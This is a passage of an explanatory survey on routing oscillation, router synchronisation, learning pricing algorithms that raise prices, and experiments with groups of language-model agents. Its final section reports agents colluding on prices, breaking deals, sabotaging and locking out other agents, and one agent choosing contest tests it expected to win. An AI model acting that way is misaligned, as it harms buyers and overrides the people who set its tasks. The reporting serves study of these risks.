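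The theorem works in one direction only. Some sets of rankings contain a dispute wheel and still have a single stable assignment, though the routers may oscillate for an arbitrarily long time before they find it. Griffin and colleagues proved that checking directly whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large network. Operators also keep their preferences secret, which makes checking harder.

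### Why ordinary business preferences are enough

On this evidence one might expect the internet to oscillate constantly. Gao and Rexford explained why it need not. Most links between networks are of two kinds. Either a customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, or two "peers" carry traffic between their respective customers for free. Gao and Rexford proved that routes always settle if networks keep to two rules and one assumption holds:

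- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
- It announces routes learned from peers and providers only to its customers.
- No network is indirectly its own provider, as it would be if A bought from B, B from C, and C from A.

The proof starts with customer routes. A network's choice among them depends only on its customers' choices, which depend only on the choices of their own customers. Since the chain of payments from customer to provider never loops back, these choices settle from the bottom up. The remaining networks have to use a peer or a provider, and their choices then settle from the top down.

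In the ring of three, suppose D is a paying customer of A, B and C. The first rule then requires A, B and C each to prefer its direct link to D, so the oscillation stops.

The rules need no central controller, and operators don't have to reveal their detailed preferences. The rules also suit the operators' interests, because a network earns money from traffic it delivers to customers and pays for traffic it sends through providers. Gao and Rexford thought this might explain why the internet had not yet suffered from endless oscillation. The only part an operator can't verify alone is the assumption about providers, but that could be checked quickly against a public register of who buys from whom.

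The company with the stuck standby link falls outside these rules because S, at its customer's request, preferred a route through its provider to one through its customer. Gao and Rexford's separate rule for backup links requires every network to rank any route that uses one below all others. Distant networks can follow this rule only if the "backup" mark travels with the announcement. In Griffin and Huston's example, the mark reached S but did not affect L's choice. If L had applied the rule, it would have gone back to M as soon as the main link was repaired.

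Even where the rules hold, they don't guarantee that routing settles quickly. *BGP Converges to stable solution in Interdomain routing* (2010) constructs a chain in which each network can make its final choice only after the one before it. With n networks, the chain takes n rounds of updates to settle.

### How often networks break the rules

In 2011 Gill, Schapira and Goldberg questioned network operators for *A Survey of Interdomain Routing Policies*. Of the 76 respondents that carried traffic for others and answered both relevant questions, 68% followed both the rule about preferring customers and the rule about announcements. Another 19% followed only the first. Some of those who broke the announcement rule did so to give neighbours good paths to Google's servers or to back each other up, and one cited "secret agreements".

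These figures are rough. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, where operators of large and complicated networks are the most active. Some respondents also seem to have taken "peer" to mean any neighbour, which would exaggerate the number of violations. But networks do make exceptions, often for good reasons. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013) notes that content providers in particular sometimes prefer a short route through a peer to a longer one through a customer. Following the rules also means giving up some performance. *Enabling Novel Interconnection Agreements with Path-Aware Networking Architectures* (2021) reports that for most of the routes BGP selects, another route exists with more bandwidth, less delay or fewer losses.

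The rules seem to describe the internet less well than they used to. In a 2003 study by Wang and Gao, 7 of 62 networks departed from the expected preferences for at least a tenth of their neighbours, though some of these departures may come from wrong guesses about which networks were customers of which. Kastanakis and colleagues repeated the study twenty years later and found that route choice depended less on business relationships than before, and that some networks gave the same preference to different kinds of neighbour.

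Gao and Rexford proved that a network can safely rank peers level with customers as long as no network peers with its own provider, either directly or through a series of other networks. They considered this condition realistic in 2001. It should be checked again because peering has since become the usual kind of link, growing from 13% of known links in 1998 to 69% in 2023.

These percentages don't measure how often routes fail to settle. The rules are sufficient for stability but not necessary, and a network that breaks them causes an oscillation only if its preferences complete a dispute wheel with those of other networks.

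### Routers that fall into step

Routers can also affect one another through timing, even without a conflict over routes. In 1988 the routers on a local network at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, which used an older protocol than BGP, each sent a routing message every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart after a failure, they were all sending their messages at the same moment. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, worked out how this could happen.

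This happened because each router restarted its timer only after it had finished sending its own message and processing any that arrived in the meantime. Suppose each message takes 0.11 seconds to process. Router A's timer goes off, and router B's goes off 0.05 seconds later, while A is still busy. Each now has two messages to handle, its own and the other's. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A's timer went off and restart their timers at that moment, so their next messages are due at the same time.

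A pair formed in this way tends to grow. A group of ten routers has ten messages to process before its timers restart, so it falls roughly a second further behind the others in every round. Eventually it overlaps with a router that is due slightly later, and that router joins the group and delays it further. Small random variations in the timers counteract this growth, because a router whose timer goes off early enough can finish and restart before the others interrupt it.

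Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 such routers with timers of about 121 seconds that varied randomly by up to 0.1 seconds either way. In one run, the routers started out unsynchronized and were all synchronized after about a day. In another run with the same settings but different random numbers, synchronized groups of up to five formed and broke up again, and the routers were still unsynchronized at the end.

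In their mathematical model, routers switch sharply from almost never being in step to almost always being in step as the network grows. The switch comes at around nine routers with a random variation of 0.11 seconds, and at around 22 with 0.3 seconds. Near this threshold, adding one router can be enough to bring the whole network into step. An engineer who tested a smaller network would have seen no sign of this. The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern, because the processing time was an estimate and the model's predicted times were two or three times longer than those in the simulations.

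Unlike the chargers on the night tariff, these routers synchronize only because they respond to one another's messages. Floyd and Jacobson also mention cases more like the chargers, such as users who all fetched the latest weather map from Colorado every hour on the hour.

Making the timers more random fixes this. In simulations that began with all 20 routers in step, a variation of 2.3 to 2.8 times the processing time was enough to scatter them, and larger variations scattered them faster. Floyd and Jacobson found that a variation of ten times the processing time works quickly under a wide range of conditions. For these routers that means about 1.1 seconds either way, less than 1% of the interval between messages. Their safest option is to draw each interval at random from between half and one and a half times its usual length.

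Another option is a timer that restarts immediately, whatever the router is doing. This keeps routers from drifting into sync, but if they all start together after a power cut, they stay in sync because nothing separates them.

How much harm synchronised routers did is less clear. In May 1992 Floyd and Jacobson sent test messages from Berkeley to Harvard and MIT and lost at least 3% of them in every run. In the MIT run they analysed, losses recurred every 90 seconds because routers in New England stopped forwarding traffic while they processed large routing updates. A software change fixed the problem. During an audio broadcast that December, 50 to 85% of the data was lost for several seconds out of every 30. These are the clearest cases of damage, but nobody could show that the routers involved were in step. The clearest synchronisation was on a different network, at Berkeley.

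### From possible to frequent

The same gap exists for routes that won't settle. The proofs show that conflicting preferences can cause endless oscillation, and under which conditions they can't. But in 2002 Griffin and colleagues did not know whether such conflicts had caused any of the instability engineers had observed on the internet. An operator who sees a route appear and disappear can't easily tell a conflict of preferences from a faulty router several networks away. Suppressing routes that change too often is a common remedy, but it only slows the oscillation.

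Stuck routes are just as hard to attribute. *A First Look into Long-lived BGP Zombies* (Xygkou, Chariton and colleagues, 2025) reports routes that stayed in routers' tables for days, weeks or even months after the network that announced them had withdrawn them. Some spread to new networks months after the withdrawal. But a lingering route doesn't by itself show that operators' preferences conflict, so these cases can't be counted as stuck backup links.

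The proofs also describe a simpler protocol than the one in use. Griffin and colleagues assume that a router's choice depends only on its rankings and the paths now available. In the 2011 survey, 76% of the operators who answered the question had not turned off a tie-breaker that favours the oldest path, so their routers' choices also depend on history. Gill and colleagues say that the tie-breaker's effect on stability is poorly understood. Laekhanukit, Vetta and Wilfong (2013) point out in *Routing regardless of Network Stability* that the standard analyses model routes but leave out the packets, so a separate model is needed to show how well data gets through while routes are changing.

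Griffin and Huston expected unintended stable states to become more common as networks added links and wrote more elaborate preferences. By Kastanakis and colleagues' figures, the number of links grew from about 35,000 in 2003 to 494,000 in 2023. To count the networks stuck in such states, a researcher would need to know which routes the operators intended, which they rarely publish. Luckie, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *R&E Routing Policy*, were still working on ways to infer networks' preferences from the outside.

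## Simulations of pricing programs that learn

Network operators write their routers' preferences, but a pricing program can work out its own rule by trial and error, so the shop that runs it may not know what the rule is. In simulated markets, such programs raise prices above the competitive level even when nobody has told them to collude. Economists disagree about whether the programs keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts, as in the repeated game between two shops, or whether the high prices are a by-product of poor learning.

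### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a method from 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. For a shop, the state is the pair of prices it and its rival charged in the last round, and the action is the price it charges next. Each cell holds a number, Q, which estimates the profit from charging that price in that state and choosing well from then on, with later profits discounted.

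In each round the program finds the row for the current state and charges the price with the highest Q. It then observes its profit and the new state, and corrects the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the old state, a is the price, π is the profit just earned, and s′ is the new state. The term "max Q(s′, a′)" is the highest number in the new state's row, and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how far the cell moves towards the new estimate in square brackets. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the cell holds 100, the shop earns 10, and the highest number in the new state's row is 110. The new estimate is 10 + 0.95 × 110 = 114.5, so the cell rises to 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 114.5, or about 102.2.

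A program that always charged the price with the highest Q would never find out whether another price is better. Pricing programs therefore explore by sometimes charging a random price. The chance of this usually shrinks as e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds so far. If β is 0.000004, a program still explores 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2% of the time after a million.

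Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best rule for a single learner in a stable environment. There is no such guarantee for two learners in the same market, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing.

### Two programs in one market

The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each program can choose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The 15 × 15 pairs of prices give 225 states, and with 15 possible prices in each state, each program's table has 3,375 cells. The programs exchange no messages and start with no knowledge of the market. A session ends when neither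 program's highest-rated price has changed in any state for 100,000 rounds.

The researchers measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated pricing programs that learn by trial and error, and measured their profits on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the monopoly level). The average was 0.85 in the main experiment of 1,000 sessions. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of α, the learning rate, and β, which sets how quickly the programs stop trying random prices.

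High prices alone don't prove collusion, since two programs that have simply failed to discover a profitable price cut would also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether the programs behaved as the theory of repeated games predicts. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, where even permanent retaliation can no longer sustain the monopoly price, the profit gain fell to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that could come from the gaps between the 15 available prices. (It rose slightly again at still lower discount factors, which the theory does not predict. The researchers put this down to a side effect of the discount factor on the speed of learning.)

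Once a pair of programs had settled, the researchers made one undercut the other for a single round, then let both follow their learned rules. The other program cut its price in the next round, and in most cases both were back at their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the price cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it, typically by 3 to 4%.

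The researchers read this as punishment that the programs had learned. They pointed out that after a small forced cut, both programs charged even less in the next round. A system that merely drifts back to its resting point would not be expected to do that. In a later exchange with critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reaffirmed in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

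### The 2026 audit

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt this market, trained 1,024 pairs of programs, and got the same pattern. After a forced price cut, prices returned to their old level or cycle in 98% of pairs, and the cut lost money in 92%. The researchers then switched off learning and exploration, so that each program's table became a fixed rule, and tested whether that rule amounted to retaliation.

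When one program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had earlier reported the same reaction to price rises. This is odd behaviour for a cartel, but it doesn't rule out collusion, because a collusive rule could in principle punish any departure from the usual prices, including increases.

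The return to high prices was also weak evidence. In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 states eventually led to the same price or cycle, so prices in those pairs would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their starting prices in 70% of trials, though they took 14 rounds on average, compared with 5 for trained pairs. Calvano and colleagues had similarly found that prices returned from every possible starting point in 92% of sessions, and took this as a sign that the programs could restart cooperation. Their point about small price cuts is also less decisive than it looks, because two fixed tables can produce almost any sequence of prices on the way back, including a dip.

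In the re-matching test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen programs from different training runs. They used an index of prices rather than profits, so its values can't be compared directly with the 0.85 above. The index fell from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 with new ones, a drop of 80%. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. If each program had learned a general rule for keeping prices high, some of the coordination should have survived. The training produced something closer to a convention specific to each pair.

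The most damaging test for the punishment reading is whether defying the threat is profitable. The forced cut tests only one kind of defiance, undercutting once and then returning to the old rule. The most profitable plan of any length against a partner's frozen rule would have raised a program's profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained. The programs never found these plans because they had almost stopped exploring by the time prices settled.

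This seems to contradict the original paper, in which about half the sessions ended in equilibrium and the programs gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think both figures can be right. As they understand the earlier calculation, it tested whether a program could earn more by changing its price for one round and then going back to its own rule. A program can sometimes earn more by changing its prices over several rounds even when no single change would raise its profit.

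The size of the gain is less certain than its existence. The main set of pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds, with periodic restarts that the original experiment did not have. When the researchers used the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4%, but they trained only five pairs this way. The audit also does not show that Q-learning programs are incapable of retaliation. The researchers wrote two retaliating rules by hand and fitted them into the same table, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves conditions under which Q-learners' rules coincide with permanent retaliation. But ordinary training in this market does not seem to produce threats that would stop a rival able to plan ahead, so the explanation that punishment sustains the high prices is not robust, although the high prices themselves are.

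### A faster learner

Other kinds of program may learn to retaliate more effectively. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same kind of market. This method replaces the table with neural networks, which can set any price within a range. When the program learns something about one price, it also adjusts its estimates for similar prices, so it needs far less experience than a program that updates one table cell at a time. It also learns where exploring is most useful.

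Some of these programs reached high prices backed by retaliation within about 50,000 rounds, while Q-learning took roughly a million. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival retaliated for one round, and prices then gradually climbed back. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and Frick describes the high prices in those cases as mutual best responses.

That description rests mainly on a one-round price cut, the same kind of test that the audit found too weak. Frick also tried cuts that lasted five rounds, and 83% of the deviations that had been unprofitable remained so. But nobody has calculated the best possible plan against these programs, which the audit did for Q-learning. The 36% is also hard to interpret by itself, because the share was 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level and there was little to defend.

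The average profit gain was about 0.30, and sessions ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Two sellers that picked prices at random from the same range would get about 0.40. So faster learning seems to have allowed strong coordination in only a minority of sessions. When a price cut was profitable, it usually earned only a few hundredths of a percent more, which a real firm would hardly notice.

### Learning errors that look like collusion

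Some programs reach high prices even though they can't retaliate. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) explains how this happens with Q-learners that have no memory of past prices and choose between a high price and a low one.

While both programs charge the high price, both earn well and their estimates for it rise. Eventually one tries the low price and earns more, and the other soon does the same. With both prices low, profits shrink, and the estimate for the low price falls in both tables. The estimate for the high price doesn't change, because Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price being charged. At about the same time in both tables, the estimate for the low price drops below the one for the high price. Both programs then switch back, and the cycle starts again.

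The return to high prices depends on timing. If the two programs change their prices at different moments, the first to go back to the high price earns little, because its rival is still charging the low one, and it cuts its price again. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, memoryless programs that updated independently set prices close to the competitive level.

A different error affects sellers that estimate demand from their own sales and ignore what rivals charge. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, analyse sellers of this kind. One of their simulated markets has two sellers, each facing this demand, apart from random noise:

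sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

If a seller raises its price by 1 and its rival does nothing, it loses 1 unit of sales. But suppose the two prices have always happened to rise and fall together. Whenever the seller's price went up by 1, the rival's did too, which sent 0.4 units back. The seller's records then show a loss of only 0.6, and it concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are. In general, the slope it estimates is:

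estimated slope = −1 + 0.4 × r

where r is how far the rival's price has tended to move when the seller's own price moved by 1. If r is 1, the seller believes that its sales are 2.5 − 0.6 × price. It maximises its revenue by charging 2.5 / 1.2, or about 2.08, which is exactly the price that a cartel of the two would choose. If r is 0, both sellers end up at the competitive price of about 1.56. In between, at 0.5, they charge about 1.79.

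Neither seller threatens the other or even observes the other's price. The outcome is not an equilibrium, because a seller with an accurate model of customer demand would cut its price and earn more.

But ignoring rivals does not reliably lead to high prices. Wu and Zeevi found that prices mostly settled above the competitive level when both sellers reduced their experiments over time at the same rate. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices stayed close to the competitive level. When both kept experimenting indefinitely, prices converged to the competitive level, because independent random changes break the link between the two prices. Sellers that take rivals' prices into account also earn more than those that don't, so a firm has a reason to stop ignoring its rivals.

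Competition between firms may not remove every such error. In Conjeaud (2023), *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, two players each choose how much their Q-learning programs explore. They tend to choose more exploration than is best for them jointly, but in every equilibrium both earn more than they would under competition.

### From simulated shops to real machines

The time these programs need is a serious obstacle outside a simulation. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that pairs of Q-learners took more than two million rounds on average to settle. Even one million rounds would take a very long time in most markets:

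| One round lasts | 1,000,000 rounds (Q-learning) | 50,000 rounds (soft actor-critic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| five minutes | 9.5 years | 6 months |
| one hour | 114 years | 5.7 years |
| one night | 2,700 years | 137 years |

Each round must last long enough for customers to respond to a new price, or the program can't learn anything from it. Five minutes might be enough for a busy online shop. A home charger that chose a starting time once a night would wear out long before it learned anything this way. Calvano and colleagues note, however, that profits begin to rise well before the learning is complete.

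A real firm would also lose substantial profits while its program tried out prices as freely as the simulated ones do, as *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out. Firms can avoid this loss by training the program privately before putting it to use. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) considers Q-learning too slow to learn in a live market.

Private training has a drawback of its own, because the program practises with a partner it will never meet in the market. Eschenbaum and colleagues paired frozen programs with new rivals before the audit did, and prices fell to the competitive level on average. When the new rival also had different costs, their collusion index was 72% lower than in training.

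Programs that keep learning can recover after being matched with new rivals. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their programs with learning switched on, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The recovery still took tens of thousands of rounds, or several years at one price an hour.

But Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained programs that were given only their own last price, not their rival's. In some of the markets they tried, these programs reached high prices and kept them when paired with programs they had not trained with, apparently because a simpler rule is less specific to one training partner. The researchers concluded that the danger may lie in how firms design their programs. If pricing specialists across an industry settle on the same simple design, programs trained separately could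 still keep prices high when they compete.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) observes that most of the literature covers only two sellers. In the original experiment, the profit gain fell to 0.64 with three sellers and to 0.56 with four. Part of the fall occurs because the table grows from 3,375 cells to more than 750,000, so each cell is updated less often. Frick found a smaller drop, from about 0.30 to 0.25, when a third seller joined. All of these simulations have far fewer sellers than the few hundred chargers in a district.

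The simulated markets are also unusually stable. Random swings in demand lowered the profit gain from 0.85 to between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on the size of the swings. A competitor that entered and left at random lowered it to below 0.60. In that case, fewer than one session in ten ended in equilibrium, and price cuts were often profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested these complications one at a time, but a real market is likely to have several at once.

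The number of prices the programs can choose from also seems to matter. In the audit, raising it from 15 to 200 with the same amount of training reduced the price index from 0.64 to 0.23. The original experiment still had a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices, but its programs trained until they settled.

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same instant. Conjeaud and colleagues found that staggered price changes had little effect on collusion when Q-learners with a memory could see their rival's current price. When they could see only the rival's average price since their own last change, they hardly colluded unless most updates coincided. On this evidence, the simulated pattern is most likely to appear in a steady market where two sellers watch each other's current prices and reprice often for years, as some neighbouring petrol stations do.

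### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Customers pay the same high price whether the programs retaliate or have merely learned badly, but a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a design that targets the threat of punishment. If the audit is right about Q-learning, that threat deters only clumsy price cuts, so removing it might change little. Against a private convention, it should work better to break up the pairs, for instance by adding a competitor or retraining a program, but only until programs that are still learning form a new convention.

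Some remedies conflict with each other. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest giving programs average prices instead of rivals' current ones, because current prices helped their Q-learners collude. But Wu and Zeevi studied sellers that misjudge demand because they ignore their rivals, and found that prices became competitive when these sellers took rivals' prices into account. In the experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues, hiding rivals' prices entirely allowed high prices to survive a change of partner. A regulator that restricted price data without knowing how the programs in a market learn could therefore raise prices.

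The cause also affects the legal case. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that without a rule of retaliation, it is harder to treat two programs' behaviour as something like an agreement. An authority could instead judge programs by their results. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews work that bases regulation on "regret", the gap between what a program earned and what the best fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. If a seller could have made much more by steadily undercutting the prices its rival actually charged, its regret is high. An authority could calculate this without first determining whether the program had learned to avoid retaliation or had never tried a lower price.

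## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Pricing programs that use Q-learning need hundreds of thousands of rounds before their prices settle. A language-model agent, a program in which a large language model plans and acts through software tools over many steps, can skip most of those rounds because it can read a description of the market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, put two such agents in a market modelled on the one Calvano and colleagues used. Prices settled after an average of 195 rounds, or about eight days at one price an hour, at 22% above the competitive level.

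These agents can also write to one another in ordinary language, so they can make explicit agreements as well as adjust tacitly.

### Agreeing on prices

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with groups of the company's own Claude models. In one, three to eight agents competed to sell goods. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every message channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

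Anthropic doesn't say how many times it ran the game or how far above cost the matched prices were. The experiment therefore shows that such agents can collude quickly, but not how often they do.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often selling agents colluded when no prompt mentioned collusion. Three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 each, and in each of ten rounds only the cheapest seller made a sale. Each agent could also send the others a short message every round. The researchers recorded collusion if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one run out of five when the agents were given a plain description of the market and the goal of maximising total profit. It happened in none when they were also advised to value long-term returns, and in three when they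 were given both that advice and a patient, long-term personality.

That makes four runs out of fifteen, too few to say much about the prompts. If the patient personality had no effect, a split as uneven as three to none would arise by chance about one time in six. The definition of collusion is also loose, because a rising price meets it without any test of whether the other sellers would have punished one that undercut them. Because the sellers announce their intentions every round, their behaviour is closer to explicit collusion, although Huang and colleagues call it tacit.

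Agents can also break their agreements with one another. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had three models from different developers run competing vending machines for a simulated year and email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance. The prisoner's dilemma would predict the broken deal. In an earlier, similar contest, which Futurism covered in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

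### What the instructions ask for

These agents all had instructions to make money in a market where colluding is a good way to do so, but none had instructions to collude. A real shopkeeper might also want to keep regular customers or stay within the law. The simulated agents faced no angry customers or competition authority, and no one lost any money.

A single line in a prompt can decide whether agents raise prices. Keppo and colleagues set their agents' patience by writing a discount factor into the prompt. Two agents with a factor of 0.95 raised prices by 22%, while two with a factor of 0 priced competitively, which fits the theory of repeated games. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an earlier study by Fish and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agents also raised prices without communicating, and seemingly innocuous changes to the prompt's wording altered how far prices rose.

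The agents also start with prior knowledge, unlike a Q-learning program. Keppo and colleagues note that the models' training texts include textbook accounts of how a few large sellers compete, so an agent may be applying a known idea instead of discovering one. Their agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's stated reasons may not match how it made its choice. Keppo and colleagues reply that the price harms buyers, whatever produced it.

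Short runs are another limitation. Keppo and colleagues ended a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, so they would have missed any later breakdown. *Who Leads and Who Collects* did not stop runs early because prices in a pilot had sometimes shifted late in a run, more so for some models than for others.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents that run on the same model with the same instructions tend to do the same thing, even when they have a huge range of options. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half the agents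 chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems.

Correlated behaviour, like that of the chargers on the night tariff, does most damage where resources are limited. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they soon flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. The agents behaved alike, but their interests also conflicted, because each agent's requests made it harder for the others to get through.

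Similarity didn't help the agents cooperate either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Unlike the programs in Tennenholtz's scheme, they had no built-in way to check that the others were identical.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

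Anthropic set 45 identical agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, with a forum where they could compare notes. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because it processed about four times as much text and roughly half of its finds lay outside the parts of the code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods performed about equally well for the amount of text processed. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and the agents in the group had built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

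Agents did less well on work that required them to depend on one another. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents on the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned those changes. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and got their changes accepted. All the games were bad. Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to fade as AI systems improve. This experiment partly supports them, although agents on two of the newer models reduced conflicts mainly by working together less.

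Pooling what agents know is also harder than pooling hazard reports from cars. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only one member knew pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the information was sufficient. The groups failed because members didn't share their private facts or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

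More trust between agents would help in that test but hurt in another, where an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so contradictions could expose the liar, but nobody told the agent to look for one. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

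Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting instructions. It assigned three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. It ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

With every model, the agents soon concluded that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, sometimes in disguise. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The fourth kind was episodes that never settled.

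With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. The 98% overstates how peaceful the Mythos 5 agents were, because in some episodes one agent shut the others out and only later reversed this. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly.

In many of the truces, the agents left one another written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they settled the conflict with a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but it would probably win. It won, and the other two accepted the result and gave up their assignments. A truce can therefore also be an uncontrolled joint outcome, because if three different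 people had set those tasks, two of them would have lost out under a procedure that none of them had approved.

The test was designed to produce conflict. All three agents had enough access to shut the others out, and no result could have satisfied all three instructions. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the percentages apply only to this setup.

Agents can also form alliances against one another. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents A, B and C queued for one computer, in that order. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, so the three jobs needed 30 hours, but only 20 hours were available at the cheap rate. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. After its first stage, A moved C to the front in four of six trials and never moved B. In some of these trials it described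 C as an ally. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to take turns and use up all 20 cheap hours, and B could not afford to finish.

The rules made this alliance easy to find. B was already next in line, so moving it to the front would have changed nothing, and 20 hours is exactly enough for two jobs. When each favour cost $80, the alliance ended once A had finished.

### Conventions and shared bias

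Groups of agents can also settle on a convention that nobody chose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with the naming game, which researchers had long used to study how people come to share words. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 met at random and each picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could remember their last five rounds but did not know that they belonged to a group.

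Agents settled on a single shared letter with all four models tested, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds across the group. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The agents earned rewards only for matching one partner at a time, not for agreeing as a group.

Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when tested alone. The researchers looked for the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M, played by agents running Llama 3.1. In their first round, agents picked M 51% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. After that, they nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

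The bias appeared after two mismatches in a row. Agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third round, agents picked M about 56% of the time overall, and each further match made M more common. Testing a single new agent would not have revealed the bias, because it appeared only after an agent had interacted with others.

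Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the letter the group had not adopted. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that had settled on the weaker letter abandoned it even without such agents.

These results depend on the reward for matching. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the experiment shows models can sustain a norm when they have a stake in it, but doesn't show which norms they would form from stakes of their own. Other critics argued that the models might just be reproducing what they had read about such experiments in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers answer that they chose a well-established setting so that they could compare the models with people and with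 theory. The objection applies less well to the bias, because it is hard to see how a published study could have taught a model to go back to M more readily than to Q.

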